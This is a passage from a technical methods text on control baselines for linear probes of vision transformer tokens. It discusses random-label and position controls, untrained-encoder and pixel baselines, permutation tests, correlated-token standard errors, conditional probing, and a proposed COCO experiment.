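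"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" (Pimentel et al., 2020) replaces control tasks with control functions, which remove some information from the representation. The gain is $I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$, where $I$ is mutual information, $T$ is the label, $R$ is the representation and $c(R)$ is what remains of it after the control function is applied. The paper compares BERT's vectors, which depend on the whole sentence, with fixed vectors that depend only on the word. BERT provided more information about grammatical tags in only five of eleven languages, and the gain was never more than 9% of the total uncertainty about the tag. For probes of image encoders, $c(R)$ could be the token's position in the grid, and the gain would be the information the token provides about the label beyond what its position provides.

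Probing is usually defended as a way to measure how easy information is to extract. An image file contains everything needed to identify a dog, but a linear classifier applied to its pixels will mostly fail. Pimentel and colleagues consider measuring ease of extraction a reasonable aim, but note that nobody has defined it rigorously and that it involves more than the number of layers in the probe.

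Their argument also affects claims about where information is stored. After one attention layer, every token depends on every patch, and two different images will almost never produce exactly the same token at a given position. With unlimited data and numerical precision, an ideal probe could therefore identify the whole image from any single token. It would recognise a dog as reliably from a token in the far corner as from a token on the dog, so the random-token baseline would match the object token in every such encoder. A claim that information is stored at the object therefore holds only relative to a limited probe.

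### What a random label can attach to in an image

Unlike words, which recur across sentences, image patches almost never recur exactly. A probe can therefore apply memorised labels to new images only if the labels depend on something that does recur.

| Each gets one fixed random label | Learnable on new images? | What high test accuracy indicates |
|---|---|---|
| image | no | the same or nearly the same image is in both training and test data |
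| patch position | yes | the probe can use position to memorise labels |
| cluster of similar patches | yes | the probe can memorise labels for types of appearance |

As a control, *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) shuffled the training labels for a 1,000-class task and left the test labels unchanged. Test accuracy was between 0.02% and 0.20%, compared with nominal chance of 0.1%. This control is useful for finding mistakes in the procedure, and repeating it many times would give a permutation test. It doesn't measure the probe's capacity to memorise, because nothing memorised in training applies to the test images.

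*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) points out that when each token gets a separate random label, held-out accuracy on those labels stays at chance by construction, so selectivity is little more than raw accuracy minus a constant. Between two points in one of its models, selectivity rose by 26.70 points and raw accuracy by 26.71. Measuring capacity with random image labels therefore requires looking at training accuracy instead.

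The image version is more informative when tokens from the same image appear in both the training and the test data. A probe can then identify the image from its lighting or from broadcast information, and the control accuracy shows how much the probe could gain by doing so.

**Positions.** On a 14 by 14 grid, with "cat" and "dog" as the real labels, the procedure is:

1. Label 98 of the 196 positions "cat" and the other 98 "dog", at random.
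2. Give every token the label of its position. The token in row 3, column 5 might count as "cat" in every image, even where it shows a sofa.
3. Train the probe on some images and test it on others.
4. Repeat with several new tables of labels, in case one happens to follow a simple pattern.

If the probe can identify a token's exact position with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses, its accuracy is

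$$p + \frac{1-p}{2}$$

In an encoder with both learned position vectors and rotary encoding, Mannes and colleagues could decode the exact position from 85.1% of tokens at the fifth layer. That decoding rate would give about 93% accuracy on this control task. When they removed the learned vectors, the rate fell to 4.1%, which would give 52% accuracy.

The form of the position code also matters. If a token encodes its row and column separately, a linear probe can only add a score for the row to a score for the column. When diagonally opposite corners of a rectangle in the grid share a label and neighbouring corners don't, no such sum can classify all four correctly, for the same reason that a linear probe failed on pairs of patches. A random table produces this pattern in about one in eight of the grid's 8,281 rectangles.

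A linear probe can therefore do badly on the position control even when row and column are easy to decode, as *Geometry without Position?* (2026) found they were in nearly all the vision transformers it tested. The probe could still use a simple regularity in the real data, such as kites being high in the picture, so a low score on the position control doesn't rule out position as an explanation of the real result.

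The experimenter can sort patches into clusters with similar pixels, perhaps 500 of them, and give each cluster a random label. Grass-like patches might be labelled "cat" and brick-like patches "dog". This is the closest equivalent of the original design, with clusters in place of words. With more clusters, the probe has more pairings to memorise. Clustering by pixels is safer than clustering by the encoder's tokens, because the probe could easily separate clusters that were formed from the same tokens it is trained on.

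### Two position controls in a study of reasoning

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, show how to separate the *possible* use of position from its actual value. They studied two language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They copied the internal vector at each reasoning step into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run produced the correct answer and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

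Earlier vectors succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far along the reasoning a vector comes from. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes to test this:

- The origin control gives each position one fixed random label, while keeping the overall success rate. A probe can learn it only by decoding position.
- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the individual vectors.

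The table gives the AUC (0.5 for guessing), averaged over 25 tasks, on questions that the probes had not seen in training.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probe can partly decode position. The within-position control shows that the real link between position and success accounts for only 0.03 to 0.05 above guessing. Most of the probe's performance must therefore come from differences between vectors at the same position. The averages hide an exception on causal judgement questions, where Qwen's probe reached only 0.524, with a selectivity of −0.021 against the origin control and 0.042 against the within-position control.

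The within-position shuffle is easy to apply to images. Suppose that 80% of the objects in the top half of the pictures are kites, 80% of those in the bottom half are skis, and the two categories are equally common overall. A probe that used only the half of the picture would be right 80% of the time. Shuffling the labels among tokens at the same position leaves this accuracy at 80%, whereas shuffling them across all positions lowers it to 50%. A probe that is 90% accurate on the real labels is therefore 40 points above nominal chance but only 10 points above what it could achieve from position alone. An average object token has no single position, so the experimenter would have to shuffle labels among objects that cover similar parts of the image.

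*Refit the Probe* (2026) confirms that exchanging whole label sequences between examples gives a baseline that differs from uniform guessing. This shuffle keeps each label at its original position. In all three of the paper's tasks, control accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the best score achievable from position alone.

### What pretraining adds

The experimenter passes the same images through the pretrained encoder and an untrained copy, then trains the same kind of probe on each encoder's outputs. The difference in probe accuracy measures the contribution of pretraining. Comparing two pretrained encoders, such as MAE and an ImageNet classifier, measures the effect of the training objective instead.

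Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, ran this comparison on a Base-size vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. For each patch in a 14 by 14 grid, linear probes predicted whether an object boundary crosses it and how far away its contents are. Sanghavi reports average precision for boundaries. Random guessing would score 0.34, the share of patches in the test images that have a boundary. For depth, Sanghavi reports average error in metres, so lower is better.

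| Layer | Boundaries, pretrained | Boundaries, untrained | Depth error, pretrained | Depth error, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input to first layer | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.99 | 1.09 |

At layer 5, the pretrained encoder scores 0.49 above guessing on boundaries and the untrained one scores 0.26 above it, so just over half of the pretrained encoder's margin needs no pretraining. At layer 12, the two encoders are almost equal, so an experimenter who probed only this last layer might conclude that the pretrained encoder had learned very little about boundaries.

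### Why random networks score above chance

Random weights can preserve the information in an image. In a Base-size encoder, a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, and the first linear map turns them into 768 numbers. A random map of this size is almost always reversible, so it keeps all the information in the patch. *UniSpace* (2026) tested this by reconstructing images from the first map's output. Reconstruction quality was 39.7 decibels with a random map and 39.3 with the pretrained one.

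Later layers can make some of this information easier to extract, even with random weights. For example, a patch of two pixels, $a$ and $b$, each black (0) or white (1), contains an edge if the pixels differ. No linear classifier can separate $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. But if a network happens to contain two units that compute $\max(0, a-b)$ and $\max(0, b-a)$, their sum is 1 for an edge and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe succeeds. A large random network contains many units of roughly this kind, which may explain why the boundary score of Sanghavi's untrained encoder rose from 0.39 to about 0.60 within three layers.

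A probe can also tell positions apart in an untrained encoder, because learned position vectors start out random but each is different. Sanghavi suggests this explains the untrained encoder's depth scores, since the lower part of an indoor photograph usually shows nearer surfaces.

A patch's position alone can predict its label fairly well. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to separate foreground patches from background in photographs with one main object. The probes were 95.8–98.2% accurate for 25 pretrained encoders, and much less accurate for untrained versions. A rule that used only the patch's position was 79.8% accurate, since photographers tend to put the subject near the centre.

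Attention also mixes tokens in an untrained network. If the initial weights are small, all query–key products are close to zero and every token receives roughly the same average of the whole image. A background token can then carry some information about the object's colour without any training.

### When pretraining makes no difference

The untrained baseline can show that a test doesn't require learned features. Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, compared pretrained and untrained encoders on microscope images. One benchmark calculates a vector for each gene from images of cells in which that gene was altered, then tests whether genes with related functions have similar vectors. Untrained vision transformers did about as well as pretrained ones on this benchmark, although the untrained encoders failed on ImageNet photographs. The pretrained and untrained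 transformers also ranked about 270,000 pairs of genes in much the same order, which suggests that they relied on similar cues.

The untrained baseline can differ greatly between datasets within one benchmark. Svatko and colleagues predicted gene activity from images of tumour tissue. For skin cancer, the best untrained encoder reached a correlation of 0.34 and the best pretrained encoder reached 0.68. For one type of kidney cancer, the correlations were 0.12 and 0.37. A score of 0.34 would therefore be close to the best pretrained result for the kidney images, but would only match an untrained encoder for the skin images.

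Two encoders may represent different information even when probes on them are equally accurate. Hewitt and Liang also tested an untrained layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. Its accuracy on grammatical tags was 96.3%, close to the 96.6% of ELMo's trained second layer, but its selectivity was 20.6, compared with 31.4 for the trained layer. They conclude that probes on the trained layer depend less on word identity.

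### Probing raw pixels

A raw-pixel baseline removes the encoder and gives the probe the pixel values of the same patch, or simple statistics such as the average brightness of each colour channel. In the gene benchmark, Svatko and colleagues recovered a substantial part of the signal from the mean, spread and skewness of each channel, which contain no information about shape. If a probe on an object's tokens does no better than a probe on its pixels, the encoder has not made the property easier to decode linearly.

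A linear probe on pixels can score low even when the image contains the information. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) blurred a small region in chest X-rays and tested whether classifiers could detect the change. A linear probe on the pixels of exactly that region scored 0.498, about the same as guessing. A convolutional network trained for the task scored 0.983, so the signal was present but not linear in the pixels.

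### Passing one control and failing the other

Random labels and random tokens test for different problems, so neither control can replace the other, as a small constructed example shows. Each photograph in the example contains a cat or a dog that covers one patch. That patch has one of 100 appearances, 50 for each species, and every appearance occurs in both training and test images. Two encoders turn the animal's patch into the same pair of numbers $(s, t)$, which is different for every appearance, with $s$ positive for cats and negative for dogs. The local encoder's background tokens contain no information about the animal, while the broadcasting encoder puts a copy of the pair in every token.

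One probe is linear, and the other is a lookup table that stores each training token with its label. The control task randomly labels half of the appearances "cat" and the other half "dog". Each cell gives three accuracies in percent: on the animal's token with real labels, on the same token with random labels, and on a background token with real labels.

| | Local encoder | Broadcasting encoder |
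|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 100, about 55, 50: passes both controls | 100, about 55, 100: passes random labels, fails random token |
| Lookup table | 100, 100, 50: fails random labels, passes random token | 100, 100, 100: fails both controls |

The linear probe has too few weights to memorise 100 arbitrary labels from two numbers, so it passes the random-label control with either encoder. But its accuracy with the broadcasting encoder still doesn't show that the species is represented mainly at the animal's position. With the local encoder, the lookup table succeeds only on the animal's token, but it would succeed with any labels, so its accuracy doesn't show that the encoder separates the species in a simple way.

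The two failures need different remedies. Replacing the lookup table with the linear probe fixes the memorisation, because the tokens separate the species linearly. Changing the probe cannot, however, make the broadcasting encoder's information local, because its background tokens are exact copies of the animal's token.

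## Comparing the controls and building one

A control can rule out an explanation only if that explanation also applies to the control. For example, an average of background tokens comes from the same scene as the object's tokens, so scene context can raise both scores and is unlikely to explain a gap between them. A blank image has no scene, so a gap between its score and the score of the object's tokens could come from the scene or the object.

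The table compares the controls for decoding an object's category. "Kept" means a factor can help the control about as much as it helps the object's tokens, "removed" means it can't help the control, and "partly" means something in between.

| Control | Class frequencies | Position | Patch count | Scene context | Broadcast information | Pretraining | Probe capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
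| Uniform guessing | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Majority-class rate | kept | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed |
| Labels shuffled between images | kept | removed | removed | removed | removed | removed | partly |
| Fixed random label for each position | kept | partly | removed | removed | removed | partly | kept |
| One random token | kept | removed | partly | kept | kept | kept | partly |
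| Equal number of off-object tokens | kept | removed | kept | kept | kept | kept | partly |
| Blank image, same footprint | kept | kept | kept | removed | removed | partly | partly |
| Object replaced by background, same footprint | kept | kept | kept | kept | removed | kept | partly |
| Untrained encoder | kept | kept | kept | partly | partly | removed | partly |
| Equal number of random tokens deleted | kept | removed | kept | kept | kept | kept | no probe |

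The same probe can gain more from memorisation on one kind of token than on another, because memorised labels help only where similar tokens recur. Training the probe to predict fixed random labels measures memorisation directly, which is the purpose of Hewitt and Liang's selectivity.

Replacing the object with plausible background comes closest to changing only the object. But it removes the object's broadcast information along with its pixels, so it can't show where in the image that information was.

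### Any signal, or the object's signal

Guessing rates and permutation tests, which compare a probe's results on real and shuffled labels, show whether the probe has found any signal, while token and image controls show whether that signal is specific to the object.

In Khajuria and colleagues' experiment, a random token from BLIP was enough to identify the primary object with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that information that helps identify the object is available across much of the image, so the result is a finding about the encoder rather than a failure of the baseline. An experimenter who kept changing the baseline until it fell to 50% would be discarding that finding.

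Conversely, a significant permutation test provides little information about the object. In *Sparse Groundings*, a probe predicted the object's grid cell with a balanced accuracy of 0.998 even though the images were blank. This result would be highly significant in a permutation test, because shuffling the labels would destroy the link between footprint and cell.

An untrained network can also pass a shuffled-label test. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) measured how similarly pairs of encoders represent a set of words, then shuffled the word labels 1,000 times among words of equal length. Every real score, including those involving an untrained vision transformer, was higher than all of its shuffled scores.

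### Which control fits which claim

| Claim | Main comparison | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| This layer encodes the category | real labels and labels shuffled between images | real accuracy is within the shuffled range |
| The object's tokens encode it | the object's tokens and the same positions with the object replaced | the two are equally accurate |
| Only the object's tokens encode it | off-object tokens with the object present and with it replaced | off-object tokens do better with the object present |
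| The model uses it | deleting the object's tokens and deleting an equal block elsewhere | both do equal damage |
| Pretraining put it there | pretrained and untrained encoders, with the same readout | the two are equally accurate |

The first claim also needs a readout that doesn't depend on the object's location, such as the CLS token. Otherwise, the choice of tokens could supply the signal.

The claim that *only* the object's tokens encode the category is the hardest to support, because a single informative group of tokens elsewhere refutes it. A low average accuracy over random tokens can miss such a group, since high-norm tokens are rare and can contain far more information than their neighbours. The claim also predicts that off-object accuracy is the same whether or not the object is present, and a non-significant difference is weak evidence for that. If accuracy rises by 1 point when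 the object is present, with a margin of error of 10 points, substantial category information could still be spreading to other tokens. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and collect enough images to rule it out.

Showing that a model uses particular information requires an intervention on the model. Instead of deleting tokens, researchers can swap them between two images that have different correct answers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) swapped selected image tokens inside the encoders of three models and counted how often the answer changed to the other image's answer. It used swaps of a whole layer as the reference. Task-relevant information was generally spread across more tokens in deeper layers, so a swap limited to one region may miss some of what the model uses.

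### A permutation test for token probes

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe the standard test, which estimates how accurate a classifier would be if the labels had no real connection with the data. For tokens, the procedure is:

1. Train the probe on the real labels and record its accuracy on the test images.
2. Shuffle the labels between images. If an image receives the label "mouse", all the tokens taken from it become "mouse".
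3. Train a new probe on the shuffled labels, and repeat every choice that depended on labels, such as the penalty on large weights.
4. Record the new probe's test accuracy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 $m$ times, and count the $b$ shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.

The p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

If none of 999 shuffles reaches the real accuracy, $p = 0.001$. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that the simpler formula $b/m$, the fraction of shuffles that reach the real accuracy, gives too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 5%, results would be significant 9.5% of the time when there is no effect.

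Retraining the probe in step 3 changes what the test measures. According to *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016), shuffling only the test labels shows whether a particular trained classifier is better than chance. Retraining shows whether the procedure can learn anything from the data. In simulations without a real effect, *Excess Separability* found that resampling the test items with a fixed probe gave false positives in up to 9% of cases, compared with 2% for a permutation test that retrained the probe.

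### Sampling error in the COCO experiment

If a probe is right on a share $a$ of $n$ independent test images, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The smallest of Khajuria and colleagues' six sets has 938 images, so its 10% test portion has about 94. At an accuracy of 0.5, the standard error is 5.2 points and the 95% margin of error is about 10 points. *Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) gives the same margin for brain-imaging studies with 100 samples.

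The six test portions have about 241, 504, 195, 214, 94 and 374 images. If accuracy is 0.5 in each, the standard error of their average is

$$\frac{1}{6}\sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{6}\frac{0.25}{n_s}} = 0.014$$

or 1.4 points. The smallest set has only 6% of the images but contributes 36% of the variance, because every set counts equally in the average.

The main location effects in BLIP are much larger than this error. The gap between a random object token and a random token is 12 points for primary objects (standard error about 1.7) and 26 points for secondary objects (standard error about 1.9). But the 1-point gap between CLIP's average and random object tokens is well within the noise.

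These errors apply only to the six chosen sets and do not include variation from training the probes. A claim about COCO objects in general also has to account for differences between sets. If the location effect varied between sets with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of its average over six sets would be $10/\sqrt{6} = 4.1$ points, however many images each set contained.

Cross-validation would reduce the error by testing on every image once. The experimenter divides the images into, say, five parts, or folds, and tests on each after training on the other four. However, the training sets overlap, so results for different folds are not independent. Varoquaux warns that the standard error across folds strongly understates the uncertainty, and *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* advises against binomial tests on cross-validated accuracies for a similar reason. A permutation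 test can repeat the entire cross-validation for every shuffle.

### Tokens from one image are not independent

Testing on ten tokens from each of the 94 images would give 940 predictions but not 940 independent ones. If the image is blurred or unusual, the probe may be wrong on all ten. Suppose each of $n$ images supplies $k$ tokens, and the results for two tokens from the same image have correlation $\rho$. The standard error is then

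$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{nk}\,\big(1+(k-1)\rho\big)}$$

At an accuracy of 0.5, this gives 1.6 points for $\rho = 0$, 3.8 for $\rho = 0.5$ and 5.2 for $\rho = 1$. If all ten tokens always succeed or fail together, the nine extra tokens add no information.

Shuffling labels token by token has the same flaw, because it assumes $\rho = 0$. With two categories, an accuracy of 55% would appear to be three standard errors above chance, but it is only one if the probe classifies either all of an image's tokens correctly or all of them incorrectly.

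*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for this kind of overcounting, which can make standard errors much too small. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a language-model reading test that had 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Kumar and Jain had about 1.4 million patch observations from 900 images, but calculated all their intervals and tests at the image level.

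*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) gives general rules for shuffling dependent data. An experimenter can exchange whole blocks, or shuffle observations within a block, as long as the dependence between observations stays the same. When the label is object category, the experimenter should exchange whole blocks, because all of an object's tokens share one label. Blocks must have the same size and structure to be exchangeable, so taking the same number of tokens from every image helps.

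The same principle applies to groups of related images, such as frames from one video. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) probed language models with sets of prompts, each set based on one scenario. In each of 1,000 permutations, they drew one relabelling per scenario, applied it to all of that scenario's training prompts, and refitted the probe.

### Repeated draws and paired comparisons

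A random-token baseline has an extra source of noise, because another draw might have selected a more informative token. Miller's formula for repeated answers from a language model also applies to repeated token draws. If $V_{\text{image}}$ is the variance between images in how often their tokens succeed, and $V_{\text{draw}}$ is the average variance between draws within an image, then averaging $K$ draws per image gives

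$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{image}} + \frac{V_{\text{draw}}}{K}\right)$$

Suppose the images' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then $V_{\text{image}} = 1/12$ and $V_{\text{draw}} = 1/6$. For 94 images, four draws instead of one reduce the standard error from 5.2 to 3.6 points. Unlimited draws would reduce it only to 3.0, because they add no images. The training tokens are also random, so the experimenter should redraw them and refit the probe.

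Comparing readouts on the same images removes some of the remaining noise, because images that are difficult for one readout tend to be difficult for the other. If the two accuracies have standard errors $\text{SE}_A$ and $\text{SE}_B$, and the results for individual images have correlation $r$, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

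For a single draw per image, the exact McNemar test makes the comparison by counting only the images on which the readouts disagree. Take these invented results for 94 images:

| | Background token right | Background token wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Object token right | 52 | 18 |
| Object token wrong | 6 | 18 |

The object token gives the correct answer on 70 images and the background token on 58. If they were equally good, each of the 24 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, and a split of 18 to 6 or more extreme would have a probability of 2.3%. A test that treated the two accuracies as coming from different images would give about 5.8%.

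According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining paired comparisons with averaged draws lets controlled experiments on language models detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could. Because averaged results are not simply right or wrong, the experimenter can calculate the difference between readouts for each image, randomly flip the signs of these differences many times, and compare the real average difference with the averages after flipping.

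### Testing many layers

With twelve independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%$. Tests of neighbouring layers are correlated, so the chance for a twelve-layer encoder is lower, but still well above 5%.

The maximum statistic corrects for this while accounting for the correlation. For every shuffle, the experimenter refits the probe at all layers and keeps only the highest accuracy. A real accuracy is significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* used this method with 10,000 shuffles to correct for trying ten feature sets in a brain-scan classifier.

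The Holm procedure is useful when the comparisons are of different kinds. It sorts $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies it to all pairwise comparisons so that users can't correct for only the ones they report. With 12 layers and 4 readouts, the smallest of the 48 p-values must be below about 0.001, which requires at least 959 shuffles.

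Neither method corrects the accuracy itself. If the experimenter picks the best of twelve layers using the test images, that layer's accuracy on those images will be too high on average. Picking the layer using separate validation images avoids this.

### What the object's tokens add

Two readouts can be equally accurate and still contain different information. Suppose a secondary object is equally likely to be a mouse, keyboard, remote control or cell phone. A background token only distinguishes desks, where the object is a mouse or keyboard, from sofas, where it is a remote control or phone. The object's token only distinguishes a mouse or phone from a keyboard or remote control. Each token alone allows 50% accuracy, so subtracting one accuracy from the other gives zero, even though the two tokens together identify the object every time.

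Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed a method that detects this. Let $B$ be the baseline token, $\phi$ the token under study, and $[B;\phi]$ the two joined into one longer vector. The usual comparison and the conditional one are

$$\text{subtraction:} \quad \text{Perf}(\phi) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

$$\text{conditional:} \quad \text{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \text{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

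Perf is the probe's performance, and the zeros replace the missing token. In the example, the conditional gain is 50 points. If the object's token were a copy of the background token, the gain would be zero. Subtracting the two tokens' separate scores gives zero in both cases.

With unlimited training data, the conditional gain is at least as large as the raw difference, because a linear probe that receives both tokens can ignore $B$. A large raw difference is therefore good evidence that the object's token adds something, but a difference of zero doesn't show whether it does.

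If performance is the negative of the average log loss, the conditional gain has an interpretation in terms of information. Let $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R)$ be the lowest average loss that any probe of a chosen type $\mathcal V$, such as linear probes, can achieve when predicting label $Y$ from $R$. The gain estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi)$$

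This quantity depends on the type of probe, and an encoder can increase it, so it avoids Pimentel and colleagues' objection.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo, using its input word vectors as $B$. By subtraction, the first layer above the input provided 0.20 bits more information about broad grammatical categories than the input did, and the second provided 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so the difference between the layers shrank by about half. In RoBERTa, another language model, this information appeared to decline in later layers when measured by subtraction, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the word vectors declined.

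For images, what the gain measures depends on the choice of $B$. It measures what the object's token adds to the rest of the image if $B$ is an off-object token, or what the token adds to knowing its position if $B$ is position. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* reports a related measure, information gain over a position-only prediction, alongside accuracy.

The method needs enough training images, because joining two tokens doubles the number of probe weights. With about 750 training images and 1,536 inputs, a probe could fit the training labels perfectly but do worse on new images than a probe on $B$ alone. Replacing the zeros with object tokens from other images makes a stricter control, like Drexlin and colleagues' shuffled registers.

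### Three measures of the gap

Let $a$ be the accuracy from the object's tokens, $a_0$ the accuracy of the control and $c$ nominal chance. Common ways to express the gap are

$$\text{raw difference} = a - a_0, \qquad \text{chance-corrected ratio} = \frac{a_0 - c}{a - c}, \qquad \text{share of error removed} = \frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The table applies them to last-layer accuracies from Khajuria and colleagues' experiment, comparing a random object token with a random token.

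| Encoder and object | $a$ | $a_0$ | Raw difference | Chance-corrected ratio | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, primary | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| BLIP, secondary | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet classifier, primary | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

Location matters more than twice as much for BLIP's secondary objects as for its primary objects when measured by raw difference, but only slightly more when measured by share of error removed. The two measures differ because the control already identifies 72% of the primary objects, which leaves less room for improvement.

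The raw difference is the easiest to test and interpret, but it shrinks as the control approaches 100%. The chance-corrected ratio measures how much of the above-chance performance is available without the object's location, but it is unstable when $a$ is close to chance. The share of error removed is useful near the top of the scale, but it is also sensitive to small changes there. For example, an improvement from 96% to 97% removes 25% of the error, the same share as in the last row of the table. Reporting $a$, $a_0$ and $c$ lets readers calculate all three.

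Sampling error in the control also affects each measure. *Excess Separability* shows this with probes that tested whether a language model had seen certain texts in training. One result's p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when the test accounted for variation in the estimated baseline instead of treating it as exact.

### A design for decoding a secondary object

The following design is a proposal, not a published protocol, but most of its parts have precedents. Khajuria and colleagues balanced pairs of objects and compared object tokens with random ones, *Sparse Groundings* used blank images and equal patch counts, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* replaced objects with generated background. The combination, the cutoffs and the sample size are new.

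The claim being tested is that a secondary object's own tokens contain linearly decodable information about its category, beyond what position, scene and tokens elsewhere in the image provide.

The experimenter selects 1,600 COCO images, 200 for each pairing of one of two primary categories with one of four secondary categories. Each image has exactly one object from the secondary categories, so that a second mouse, for example, can't count as background. The images are 448 pixels square, which gives DINOv2-Large a grid of 32 by 32 tokens. The object must fill at least four patches by half or more each, so the conclusions won't apply to smaller objects.

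**Readouts.** Every readout is the average of four tokens, whatever the size of the object, so patch count can't reveal the category.

| Readout | Image | Token positions |
|---|---|---|
| Object | original | four random patches at least half filled by the object |
| Background | original | four matched patches without any of the object's pixels |
| Blank | uniform grey | the same as for the object readout |
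| Removed, object positions | object replaced by generated background | the same as for the object readout |
| Removed, background positions | object replaced by generated background | the same as for the background readout |

For each object token, the experimenter draws a background token from the same image whose norm is in the same decile of that image's token norms. The norms come from the layer under test, before any normalisation. The experimenter makes separate draws at three distances from the object: under 16 pixels, 16 to 64 pixels, and over 64 pixels. The farthest draw is the main control.

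Kumar and Jain's results support these cutoffs. After they controlled for position in the image, background tokens more than 16 pixels from an object showed almost no extra sensitivity. They also found that tokens near objects tended to have lower norms, so matching on distance alone would change the mix of norms. If an image has no suitable token at some distance, the experimenter leaves that image out of the comparison at that distance for both readouts.

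Another readout averages the four highest-norm background tokens, most of which matching would exclude. If only the object's tokens encode its category, a probe should also fail to predict the category from this average.

**Probe.** The experimenter uses five-fold cross-validation and keeps all versions of an image in the same fold. They fit a separate linear probe to each readout with the regularised least squares that Raghu and colleagues used. They choose the penalty on large weights beforehand, using other images, much as Kong and Li fixed theirs before testing. Permutation tests are fast with this probe because its exact solution multiplies the labels by a matrix that doesn't depend on them, so the experimenter can calculate the matrix once and reuse it for every shuffle.

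The experimenter tests layers 6, 12, 18 and 23, draws the tokens 20 times and averages the results for each image. To test for any signal, the experimenter shuffles the secondary labels 999 times among images that share a primary object and a fold, using the maximum statistic across the four layers to correct for multiple tests. To compare two readouts, the experimenter randomly flips the sign of each image's difference between them and applies a Holm correction across layers and comparisons. A conditional probe then measures what the object readout adds to the background readout, with object readouts from other images in place of the zeros.

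With 1,600 images, an accuracy of 0.5 has a standard error of about 1.25 points. If two readouts have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has about the same standard error. A single comparison at the 5% level would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.5 points. The Holm correction lowers that chance and averaging draws raises it. The calculation is approximate because the training sets overlap.

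The table gives invented accuracies in percent to illustrate how to interpret the results. Guessing would score 25%.

| Object | Background | Blank | Removed, object positions | Removed, background positions | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 35 | 25 | 34 | 34 | The object's tokens encode its category, and little of this reaches the sampled background. |
| 80 | 60 | 25 | 34 | 34 | The category is easiest to decode at the object, but the encoder also broadcasts it. |
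| 80 | 79 | 25 | 34 | 34 | The encoder broadcasts the category so widely that location makes almost no difference. |
| 80 | 78 | 25 | 77 | 77 | The scene predicts the category, so the score is weak evidence about the object. |
| 80 | 35 | 79 | 79 | 34 | The choice of token positions reveals the category. |
| 80 | 35 | 25 | 70 | 34 | Removing the object left local traces of its category. |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | The probes found no linear signal at these layers. |

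In the first three rows, the 34% background accuracy without the object measures what the scene alone provides. Any increase when the object is present comes from information broadcast by the object rather than from scene context. In the third row, the conditional probe would show whether the object's tokens still add anything.

The scene may be so informative that the object's pixels add little, so the fourth row doesn't show that the encoder ignores the object. Swapping the object for one from another category, with the scene unchanged, would directly test whether it does.

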